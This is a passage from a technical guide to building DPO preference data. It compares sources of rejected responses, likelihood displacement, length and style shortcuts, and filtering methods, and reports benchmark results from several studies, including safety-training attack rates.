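| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 (7B) | 65.9 | 65.1 |

The table shows only the best smaller model for each student, but in all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, rejected responses from the smaller model gave better results than either kind of the student's own errors. For the 7B and 14B students, DPO on their own errors was worse than no DPO. Label noise can't explain this, because the tests had checked every answer in every condition.

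In all nine coding comparisons, Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B also supplied better rejected answers than the 14B, 32B and 72B students did, so the benefit doesn't depend on the smaller model and the student being from the same family.

The advantage is smaller on other measures. When the 72B student gave only its most likely answer to each problem, it scored 68.1 to 68.6 with smaller models' errors and 68.3 and 68.0 with its own. On four outside coding benchmarks combined, the 32B student did worse with errors from two of the five smaller models than with errors from its original version. Results were similar in maths, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen responses. The 14B student scored 83.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a 3B model's errors and 81.3 with its original version's. The 72B student did slightly worse with errors from three of the four smaller Qwen models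 than with its own.

Cai and colleagues also mixed the two sources for the 14B student. The rejected answers came from Llama-3.2-1B for a random share of the prompts and from the student's original version for the rest.

| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code accuracy | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

Accuracy rose at every step, but about half of the total gain came from the first quarter. A builder who already has a dataset of the student's errors could therefore benefit from replacing only some of them.

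Smaller models also take less compute to run, although the size of the saving depends on how it is measured. Cai and colleagues estimate that they use 2 to 108 times less compute, measured as parameters times tokens. In a timed test with eight answers per prompt, the 14B model took 2.37 GPU hours, the 3B model 0.64 and the 0.5B model 1.22. The 0.5B model was slower than the 3B model partly because its wrong answers were much longer. A few GPU hours is little compute in any case, so accuracy is the better reason to use a smaller model, at least for students of this size.

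### What the weaker errors teach

Cai and colleagues damaged a smaller model's wrong answers in stages to find out which part of them helps. *Reassigned* gave each prompt a real wrong answer to a different prompt. The researchers renamed the function to fit and checked that the answer failed the new prompt's tests. *Shuffled* also scrambled the order of the code tokens in the reassigned answers, so they no longer formed a program. *Gibberish* replaced each rejected answer with meaningless text of the same length.

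| Student | More SFT only | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response was hardly better than further SFT, except with the 7B student, so DPO needs more than just any text to suppress. Wrong answers to other prompts recovered between half and all of the gain that wrong answers to the same prompt had over gibberish, and even shuffled code tokens beat gibberish at every student size. Some of the benefit therefore comes from general features of weak code, such as the tokens it tends to use, rather than from mistakes on the same problem. Matching the error to the prompt mattered most for the 72B student, adding 1.17 points.

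Comparing the two tables also shows that the 7B, 14B and 32B students were less accurate when trained with either kind of their own errors as rejected responses than with gibberish.

Cai and colleagues suggest that these errors are near misses. After SFT on GPT-4o's answers, a student's wrong program looks much like a GPT-4o program with one bug, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of good code. Their example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. Pairing the correct `max(xs)` with a rejected `min(xs)` teaches the student to take the maximum. Pairing it with a rejected `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative, teaches the student to drop the zero but does nothing to reinforce taking the maximum. The near miss is more useful if the student makes exactly this mistake, but less useful if it still confuses `min` and `max`.

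### How likely the student finds the error

A near miss should have a high reference likelihood, and the measurements are consistent with this. Under the 14B student's reference model, the average token probability was about 0.92 for the student's own errors after SFT and 0.68 for the 0.5B model's errors. For every student, sources of rejected responses with a higher average likelihood tended to give lower accuracy after DPO. The correlation was −0.97 for the 7B student and −0.75 for the 32B student, although each correlation is based on only five to eight sources.

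To test whether likelihood itself matters, Cai and colleagues sampled eight wrong answers per prompt from each source. They then picked one with low likelihood under the 14B student's reference model, one with high likelihood and one at random. They kept only prompts where the three picks failed the same share of tests and had similar lengths.

| Author of the rejected answers | Unlikely | Random | Likely |
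|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Original 14B | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Unlikely errors gave higher scores than likely ones for every source, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. The sampling error of a single score is up to 0.7 points, so a small difference in any one row is weak evidence, but the same order in all five rows is more convincing.

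However, likelihood explains only a small part of the advantage of smaller models. The unlikely errors from the original 14B model and the random errors from the 3B model had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, but training on them gave 59.91 and 62.86, respectively. Cai and colleagues don't identify the source of this gap of about three points. They also tried the size of the gradients, the DPO margins and the changes in likelihood during training, but none of these reliably ranked the smaller models' errors above the student's own.

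### The transfer bound in words

The paper's theory treats a rejected response as useful if it moves the student in a helpful direction. The helpful direction is the one in which a small change to the student would most improve its score on the task. Replacing one rejected response with another changes the first DPO update. The replacement's *transfer score* is the part of that change that lies along the helpful direction, and it can be positive or negative.

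Two numbers then describe a source of rejected responses compared with a baseline source. The *transfer mass* $a$ is the average size of its transfer scores, ignoring their signs. The *adverse share* $c$ is the fraction of that total that points the wrong way. Harmful movement cancels an equal amount of helpful movement, so the net transfer is $a(1-2c)$, and the bound on the student's gain over training with the baseline source is

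$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; K\,a\,(1-2c) - E$$

$K$ grows in proportion to the total amount of training, and $E$ is an error term that grows with the square of that amount. A source with $a=1$ and $c=0.3$ has a net transfer of 0.4, the same as a source with $a=0.5$ and $c=0.1$. If half or more of the movement is adverse, the bound guarantees nothing. In a long run, the guarantee fails even for a good source, because $E$ eventually exceeds the first term.

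The bound also implies that the net transfer of a mixture of two sources is the weighted average of their individual net transfers, which is why Cai and colleagues ran the mixing experiment. But nobody can measure $a$ or $c$ before training, and the theory assumes that the model's response features stay fixed as it learns. The claim that smaller models have better values comes from the experiments, not the formula.

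### When the two responses are nearly the same

A rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one can lower the probability of both. The gradient in the first section shows why. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the directions in which the parameters must move to raise the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, and the chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to

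$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l) = \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO gradient step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$, so the chosen response becomes less likely if the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

| | Similar pair | Dissimilar pair |
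|---|---|---|
| $g_w$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| $g_l$ | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Change in the chosen response | −2 | +2 |
| Change in the rejected response | −3 | −6 |
| Change in the lead | +1 | +8 |

In the similar pair both responses lose probability, but the rejected one loses more, so the loss still falls.

Razin and colleagues turn this idea into a score for each pair. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) compares the two responses' hidden embeddings, the vectors a model computes as it reads text. A pair with a high score is likely to cause likelihood displacement. Because CHES depends on how the model represents the responses, it can flag different pairs than a count of shared words would.

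In one test, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores reduced the problem. This was safety training, where the opposite of a good answer is dangerous, whereas in a maths dataset the lost probability might go to a harmless rewording.

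A small edit is therefore safest when it sharply changes the meaning. In the shirt example, changing £50 to £55 produces two responses that differ in one token, while changing "80%" to "20%" alters the reasoning and everything that follows from it.

### Why the rejected response can matter both little and a lot

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected responses matters much less than that of the chosen ones. This seems at odds with the gains of several points that Cai and colleagues got by changing only the author of the rejected responses. Part of the explanation is that Pan and colleagues varied quality, while Cai and colleagues varied the author of answers that were all wrong.

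The effects are also closer in size than the headlines suggest. Pan and colleagues' 2.9-point gain on AlpacaEval from worse rejected responses is similar to the 1.0 to 2.5 points by which Cai and colleagues' best smaller sources beat continued SFT. Once a builder has decided not to use the student's own errors as rejected responses, the choice among smaller models makes little difference, since sources from 0.5B to 7B all gave the 14B student scores between 61.6 and 62.6.

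The tasks differ as well. AlpacaEval rewards good conversational answers, and a model learns little about how to write one from a poor rejected response. Code clearly passes or fails, and the students had already learned to imitate GPT-4o's programs before DPO began, so they had less left to learn from the chosen responses.

Yan and colleagues' maths experiment is harder to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' pattern. With official solutions as the chosen responses, replacing the student's errors with a smaller model's answers helped the 33B student, which fits the pattern, but hurt the 13B one. However, the experiment labelled the smaller model's answers by source alone, and the students hadn't gone through SFT on solutions by the same author as the chosen responses.

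These results narrow the earlier advice to start from the student's own samples on tasks with a verifier. They don't contradict that advice when both responses come from the student, because Cai and colleagues didn't test that setup. When an outside model writes the chosen responses and the student has already learned to imitate that model, it is better to start from a smaller model's verified errors.

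### Signs of a bad rejected response

The DPO loss can fall even when the rejected response is a bad one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can minimise the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and beta is 1. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.001, the loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.02, although the chosen response is now half as likely.

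| Result of training | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Chosen response doubles | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Both fall | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.04 |

The last row has the lowest loss by far, yet the model now writes a response outside the pair 90 percent of the time. Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately would show this.

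These curves can reveal a failing run, but they don't show which of two working sources is better. In Cai and colleagues' 14B runs, the chosen responses lost probability with every source. Their average log-probability fell by 10.2 with the 3B model's errors, which produced one of the best students, and by only 6.8 with the SFT student's own errors, which produced the worst. The rejected responses' average log-probability fell by 63.5 and 16.3, respectively. In the comparison that included gibberish, the gibberish responses lost probability fastest, but the student learned almost nothing from them.

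The more useful check is to train a second copy of the student on the same chosen responses with SFT alone. If the DPO model does no better than this copy on held-out problems, the rejected responses add nothing, and if it does worse, they do harm. Counting the problems that the student solved before DPO but fails afterwards helps show where the harm occurs. In the 14B runs, that number ranged from 215 of 5,000 when the rejected responses were the 7B model's errors to 324 when they were the 1.5B model's, although both sources raised accuracy overall.

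## Length, style and source differences learned by accident

Changing the source of a rejected response also changes its length, layout and vocabulary, and DPO learns from every systematic difference between the two sides, including unintended ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows why with a simplified model in which a response's change in log-probability is a weighted sum of its features. The DPO margin is then a weighted sum of the feature differences between the two responses. Some features determine quality, while *spurious* features predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Putting more weight on either kind lowers the loss.

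Length is easy to learn because it means the same thing for every prompt, so the updates from thousands of pairs push the model in the same direction, while what makes an answer correct changes from prompt to prompt. The student that ended up writing 81 bold headings had learned another feature that stays the same across prompts.

### What a length-only rule scores

In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the chosen response is the longer one in 800. A rule that always picks the longer response gets 80 percent of the labels right without using the prompt. DPO can learn this rule by giving the longer response a fixed margin over the shorter one. The loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the model's implied preference for the longer response is also 80 percent.

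| | Pairs | Margin | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 800 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Shorter response chosen | 200 | −1.39 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50, although the model has learned nothing about quality. The weight of each of the 800 pairs has dropped from 0.50 to 0.20, so anything else the model could learn from them now counts 40 percent as much as it did at the start. The weight of each of the 200 exceptions has risen to 0.80, so their combined push against the rule (200 × 0.80) now equals the push for it (800 × 0.20).

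At a beta of 0.1, that margin would multiply the odds of generating the longer of two equally good answers by about a million, although the increase in real runs is far smaller.

### Habits that identify the author

The weak-over-weaker datasets described earlier always mark the larger model's response as chosen, so any habit that the two models don't share predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. Suppose the chosen model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model shows it in a share $p_r$. If the two models write independently, a rule that uses only this feature has an accuracy of

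$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its answers and the rejected model in 30 percent. Only the chosen response has them in 49 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one in 9 percent. A rule that prefers the response with bullet points picks at random in the other 42 percent, so it is right 49 + 21 = 70 percent of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this figure.

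A check on the whole dataset can miss a style difference that exists within each subject. For example, the chosen model might use bold text in 80 percent of maths answers and 20 percent of code answers, while the rejected model does the opposite. If the dataset has equal numbers of maths and code pairs, both models use bold half the time overall, and a rule that picks the bolded answer, breaking ties at random, finds the chosen one only 50 percent of the time. If the rule is reversed for code, it is right 80 percent of the time in both subjects. A language model can easily tell maths from code, so it can learn to use bold in one and avoid it in the other.

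Curci and colleagues measured length in five datasets of this type and in the original preference data for Allen AI's OLMo 2 1B, which was built using many models and an LLM judge.

| Chosen / rejected | Pairs with a longer chosen response |
|---|---|
| Many models, LLM judge | 55% |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% |
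| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% |

They then trained several students on each set of responses, using the same prompts. The table gives the average change in points over seven benchmarks.

| Student | Many models, judge | One pair of models (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
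| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Each pair in the nine-model datasets came from two models drawn at random from different tiers of a benchmark ranking, which recovered part of the lost gain for three of the four students. During training, students given the single-pair data ordered about 27 percentage points more of the pairs correctly than those given the judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. This would be expected if they had learned the habits of the models that wrote the responses.

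This doesn't settle the conflict with Geng and colleagues, whose pairs from two Qwen models matched the Tülu 3 data. The consistency of those pairs may have helped the student, but they were consistent in style as much as in quality. Curci and colleagues changed the responses along with the number of authors and didn't remove the style differences directly, so they haven't shown that style caused the shortfall. They also report that learning rates suitable for the judged data often damaged students trained on single-pair data, so lower rates are worth trying before giving up on such data.

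### How a small length bias grows

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on TL;DR summaries, where chosen responses were on average 5 and 8 percent longer than rejected ones, respectively. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller beta made the answers even longer.

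Comparing lengths in the data therefore understates the risk. Park and colleagues found that the score DPO implicitly gives a response had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the score's variation on the trained model's own answers. The bias appeared mainly on text unlike the training pairs.

R-DPO corrects for length by adding $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. When runs were matched on average answer length, R-DPO's win rates were higher than plain DPO's by close to 20 percent on dialogues and 15 percent on summaries. On the dialogue data, plain DPO reached its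 best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers had already almost doubled in length. The R-DPO run kept improving for two passes.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) extended the problem from length to any visible attribute. They signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that signal gender and race, and simulated 60 biased annotators. The average bias was about 1 on the log-odds scale, so a typical annotator would pick the favoured kind of name in 73 percent of comparisons between equally good answers. The model used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, but afterwards it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

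Their method gives each annotator a bias parameter. The loss adds it to the margin when only the chosen response has the attribute and subtracts it when only the rejected one does. The method removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift in signatures. On MultiPref, a dataset with four real annotators for each of 10,461 comparisons, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO caused, without lowering judged quality.

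Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on every remedy. Preference labels can't show whether an attribute makes answers better or all the annotators wrongly favour it, so the builder has to decide whether longer answers are a fault.

### Several authors in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what happens when the chosen and rejected responses in safety data come from different sources. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT on a mix of general and safety data, then with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the pairs. In some datasets, the chosen response always came from outside and the rejected one always came from the model being trained. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool.

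The students were tested on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst of five possible harm scores, so lower percentages are better.

| Chosen / rejected | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response / student | 51% | 68% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o / student | 53% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Larger model / student | 47% | 68% | 54.8% |
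| Best / worst from six similar-sized models | 39% | 40% | 28.3% |
| Best / worst from all eleven models | 25% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best / worst from the student alone | 10% | 29% | 14.3% |

Pairs from the student alone gave the lowest rate for all six models. When the comparison was repeated on general prompts, the choice of dataset made almost no difference to scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so those scores would not have revealed the safety problem.

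Two measurements suggest that the students had learned to recognise the source. When the chosen response always came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly on pairs from the student alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. It scored nearly every GPT-4o response close to 1 and nearly every student response close to 0, but the chosen and rejected scores overlapped when one model wrote both responses. Across the models and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier separated the responses moderately well. When it separated them very badly, the pairs probably contained too little signal about safety.

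But the worst datasets also lacked a safety check. Their responses were labelled by source, so some pairs may have had a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. The fairer comparison is between the three datasets that used the reward model, where the gap is 8 to 14 points. On a cruder test that looks for refusal phrases, however, pairs from all eleven models did at least as well as the student's own pairs for every student.

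The paper also tries to find the feature responsible, starting from the first row of the table, where Llama-2-7B had an attack rate of 51 percent. Matching the average lengths changed the rate to 49 percent, removing formatting marks changed it to 60 percent, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores changed it to 53 percent. With 100 test prompts, none of these changes is clearly more than noise. Either the students used some other difference, or they switched to another when the first was removed.

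### Reward margin against distance

A wide reward margin is more useful if the two responses don't differ in much else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this idea into a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12}{e+p+1}$$

The numerator uses the reward model's scores for the two responses. The denominator is $e+p+1$, where $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs both have a reward margin of 0.04, the numerator is 0.01 for each, and a pair with a denominator of 200 scores three times as high as a pair with a denominator of 600.

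Huang and Goyal built five datasets from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For three, they paired the best and worst of five responses from one model, ranked by reward. For the other two, they paired a response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B. In one of these, they labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred, and in the other they always preferred Gemma's. The table shows DCRM, with LLaMA-2 as the student and multiplied by 100,000, and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

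| Training pairs | DCRM | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Student / student | 4.54 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma / Gemma | 2.87 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral / Mistral | 1.59 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward decides | 1.13 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.3 | 17.8 |

The paper's main table gives 10.3 for the last figure, but this appears to come from a different dataset, Gemma over Llama 3. The appendix lists both datasets and gives 17.8 for Gemma over Mistral. Using the 17.8 figure, the claim that fixed labels left students worse than no DPO holds for raw win rates but not for length-controlled ones.

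When Gemma's responses were always the chosen ones, LLaMA-2 picked up Gemma's use of emoji and formatting. Of the ten tokens whose frequency in LLaMA-2's answers rose the most, five were pieces of emoji and most of the others were formatting marks. In a maths experiment, the chosen responses were human solutions and the rejected ones came from the model being trained. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 23.9 to 18.2 percent, and it learned to write more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations.

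A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the student's gain on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. The difference in log-probability alone had a correlation of −0.55 on AlpacaEval, so the full formula predicts only slightly better than one of its parts. The datasets in which one model wrote both responses also had an advantage, because each pair was the best and worst of five samples, while the datasets that paired two models had only one sample from each.

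Best-of-$N^2$ pairing scores every possible pair from a pool of responses and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. For pairs whose responses come from two different sources, Huang and Goyal also selected from the same larger pool by reward margin alone, to show how much the distance terms add.

| Student | One sample from each author | Widest reward margin in the pool | Highest DCRM in the pool |
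|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 14.1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20.0 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 22.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 |

The distance terms added 0.6 to 2.8 points, and the rest of the gain came from the larger pool. For pairs that the students wrote themselves, the method added 0.05 to 2 points. It takes little compute to try when the responses and scores already exist, especially without the log-probability term, which needs a pass through the student.

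### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| One model writes both responses and a scorer labels them | Sampling and scoring several responses per prompt |
| Match the lengths | Lost pairs, and lost detail where longer answers are better |
| Minimal edits | A capable editor, and a risk that both responses lose probability |
| Balance the authors | Lost pairs, or several models to run |
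| Correct the loss | The builder must name the feature and set the strength of the correction |
| Length-controlled evaluation | Little, but it leaves the training data unchanged |

Generating both responses with one model prevents DPO from learning to prefer one source over another, but a scorer that rates longer answers higher can still introduce a length bias. The direction of the length difference can vary. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), chosen responses were generally shorter than rejected ones in the Phi-3 data and longer in the Llama 3 data. When responses come from different sources, the earlier advice to let a scorer choose the preferred one in each pair still applies.

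Matching length by discarding pairs would leave only 400 of the 1,000 in the invented dataset, 200 of each kind. It can also remove a real preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on reward models in which length balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. A better target than equal length is that extra words alone shouldn't make a wrong answer beat a correct one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this target for reward models.

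A minimal edit changes only what makes the answer better or worse. Earlier projects had a stronger model revise a poor response and used the revision as the chosen one. But similarity alone isn't enough. When Huang and Goyal picked the most similar pairs and ignored the reward margin, LLaMA-2 scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.4 for ordinary best-worst pairs. Near-identical pairs also risk likelihood displacement.

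Balancing the data by model means that each model supplies about as many chosen responses as rejected ones. In Huang and Goyal's reward-labelled data, Gemma wrote about 70 percent of the chosen responses. At that ratio, balancing 1,000 pairs would mean keeping 300 with Gemma's response chosen and 300 with the other model's, and discarding 400. The alternative is to use responses from many models, as Curci and colleagues did with nine.

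Correcting for length in the loss keeps all the pairs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10 to 40 percent shorter and better performance. The loss can also divide each response's log-probability by its length, but Curci and colleagues used such a loss throughout and still saw weak results from single-pair data.

Length-controlled evaluation corrects for length but can miss other faults. When Gemma's responses were always the chosen ones, LLaMA-2's length-controlled score rose from 12.6 to 13.3 while its raw win rate fell from 10.4 to 9.0. Anyone who looked only at the length-controlled score would have missed the emoji. Both scores are worth reporting, along with average length and counts of formatting marks before and after training.

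### A classifier test before training

A simple classifier can show how much of the label is predictable from surface features:

1. Split the dataset by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test parts.
2. For each response, record its length and count features such as bold text, headings, bullet points, emoji and mathematical notation.
3. Subtract one response's values from the other's, in random order, and train a logistic regression to predict which response is the chosen one.
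4. Measure its accuracy on the test part, for the whole dataset and for each subject separately.

The classifier doesn't see the prompt, so it can't directly measure whether an answer fits the question. A score near 50 percent means that the recorded features barely predict which answer was preferred, whereas DPO could lower its loss without learning much about quality if the score is near 100 percent. The features need testing together because several weak predictors can be more accurate in combination. If three independent features each predict the label 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time.

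Curci and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K answers, using a classifier with eleven formatting features and no length measure. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.83 on one single-pair dataset and 1.00 on another. One of these datasets came from an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias, so checking length alone would not have flagged it.

There is no established cut-off for the score. A moderate score isn't proof of a fault, because some surface features legitimately reflect quality, as when a response breaks off halfway. Pairs from a single author give a useful baseline score. The features with the largest weights show what the builder would be teaching the model.

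A low score rules out only the shortcuts that the listed features can capture. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for such shortcuts, found that length still predicted the rejected response in a subset that its makers had built to be length-neutral. Adding word counts to the features, or replacing the logistic regression with a small text classifier, catches more shortcuts but also picks up more real differences in quality.

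The test should come last, on the exact pairs used for training, because selection can create a bias that the full dataset didn't have. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), the chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3 percent of the full pool. After one automatic method kept the most valuable tenth of the pairs, that share was 80.6 percent.

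## Filtering and selecting pairs before training

Careless selection can distort a dataset, but most finished datasets contain pairs from which the student learns nothing or learns the wrong thing. Builders mainly use six filters to remove them.

| Filter | Keep a pair if | What it takes to compute | Share removed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | A reward model also scores the chosen response higher | Two scores per pair | 20–30% of most public datasets |
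| Prompt quality | An LLM judge rates the prompt good or excellent | One rating per prompt | Under 25% of most datasets, 35% of one |
| Minimum gap | Its reward margin is among the widest | The same two scores | 60% |
| Minimum quality | Its responses score well in absolute terms | The same scores, or a reference answer per prompt | 25–67% |
| Difficulty | The student finds it neither very easy nor very hard | A short DPO run | 0–60%, depending on the threshold |
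| Influence | Training on it helps on held-out pairs | Gradients, or two short DPO runs | 36–48%, combined with difficulty |

The difficulty and influence filters depend on the student, so two students can keep different pairs from the same dataset.

### Agreement with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues tested this filter on five public datasets. They scored every response with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and dropped each pair whose rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on the full and filtered versions. The student averaged 50.09 over 14 benchmarks before DPO.

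| Dataset | Size | All pairs | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 data | 272,898 | 53.96 | 54.94 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.39 | 52.85 |
| ORPO mix, drawn from other open datasets | 44,218 | 52.09 | 52.96 |
| HelpSteer2, with human ratings | 10,681 | 50.44 | 51.36 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs, working code over code with planted bugs | about 55,000 | 50.16 | 50.62 |

The filter helped on all five datasets, although it removed 20 to 30 percent of the pairs from each dataset except the code one. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, more than half of the improvement came from TruthfulQA and HumanEval, a small set of programming problems.

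A smaller, filtered dataset can be better than the full one. Suppose the dataset's labels and the reward model agree on 75 percent of pairs, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The agreement formula from the labelling section then gives each an error rate of 14.6 percent. The filter keeps only pairs on which both are right or both are wrong, so the share of wrong labels falls to 2.9 percent. By the $(1-2e)^2$ rule, the 100 unfiltered pairs are worth 50 clean ones, and the 75 filtered pairs are worth 67.

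Under the same assumptions, half of the removed pairs had correct labels, so swapping their labels would introduce as many errors as it corrected. Dropping the pairs is the better choice.

The assumption that the labels and the reward model make independent mistakes is too generous, because FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback. If both favour long answers, the filter keeps the resulting errors, which then make up a larger share of the data. Djuhera and colleagues also tried a second reward model on two of the datasets, and its score gaps had a similar distribution but with more extreme values in both directions.

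### Prompt quality and the mix of tasks

A vague prompt such as "Make it better" gives a labeller little basis for choosing between two responses, so labels on such prompts are close to random. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate each prompt's clarity, specificity and structure on a scale from very poor to excellent. It rated more than 75 percent of prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where 35 percent were rated below good. Prompts with higher ratings tended to have chosen responses with higher reward scores.

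They combined this filter with others to build a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets:

1. Keep prompts rated good or excellent, and drop those rated very easy.
2. Keep pairs whose label agrees with the reward model.
3. Drop the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses in each dataset, or the lowest 80 percent in the code dataset, so that code doesn't dominate.
4. Remove duplicate prompts, since the Tülu 3 data already contain much of UltraFeedback.

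These steps cut about 440,000 pairs to 170,000. Models trained on the remaining pairs did slightly better on average than those trained on the Tülu 3 data, but worse on instruction following and code. The filters had removed many requests for information and many reasoning prompts, so Djuhera and colleagues added more maths and code pairs, then more information requests and reasoning prompts, even where the prompts were only average. The final version has 190,000 pairs.

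| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 data, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture, label agreement only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, prompt quality and task balance | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| All filters, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| All filters, task balance restored, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Filtering for label agreement alone improved each dataset separately, but the mixture selected this way did worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. The most likely reason is that the other four datasets are weaker on their own and diluted the mixture. Filtering only the Tülu 3 data for label agreement takes less work, and in the earlier table it brought the Llama student's score to 54.94. That score is higher than the 170,000-pair mixture's, and the improvement over the unfiltered Tülu 3 data is nearly half of what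 the final mixture achieved.

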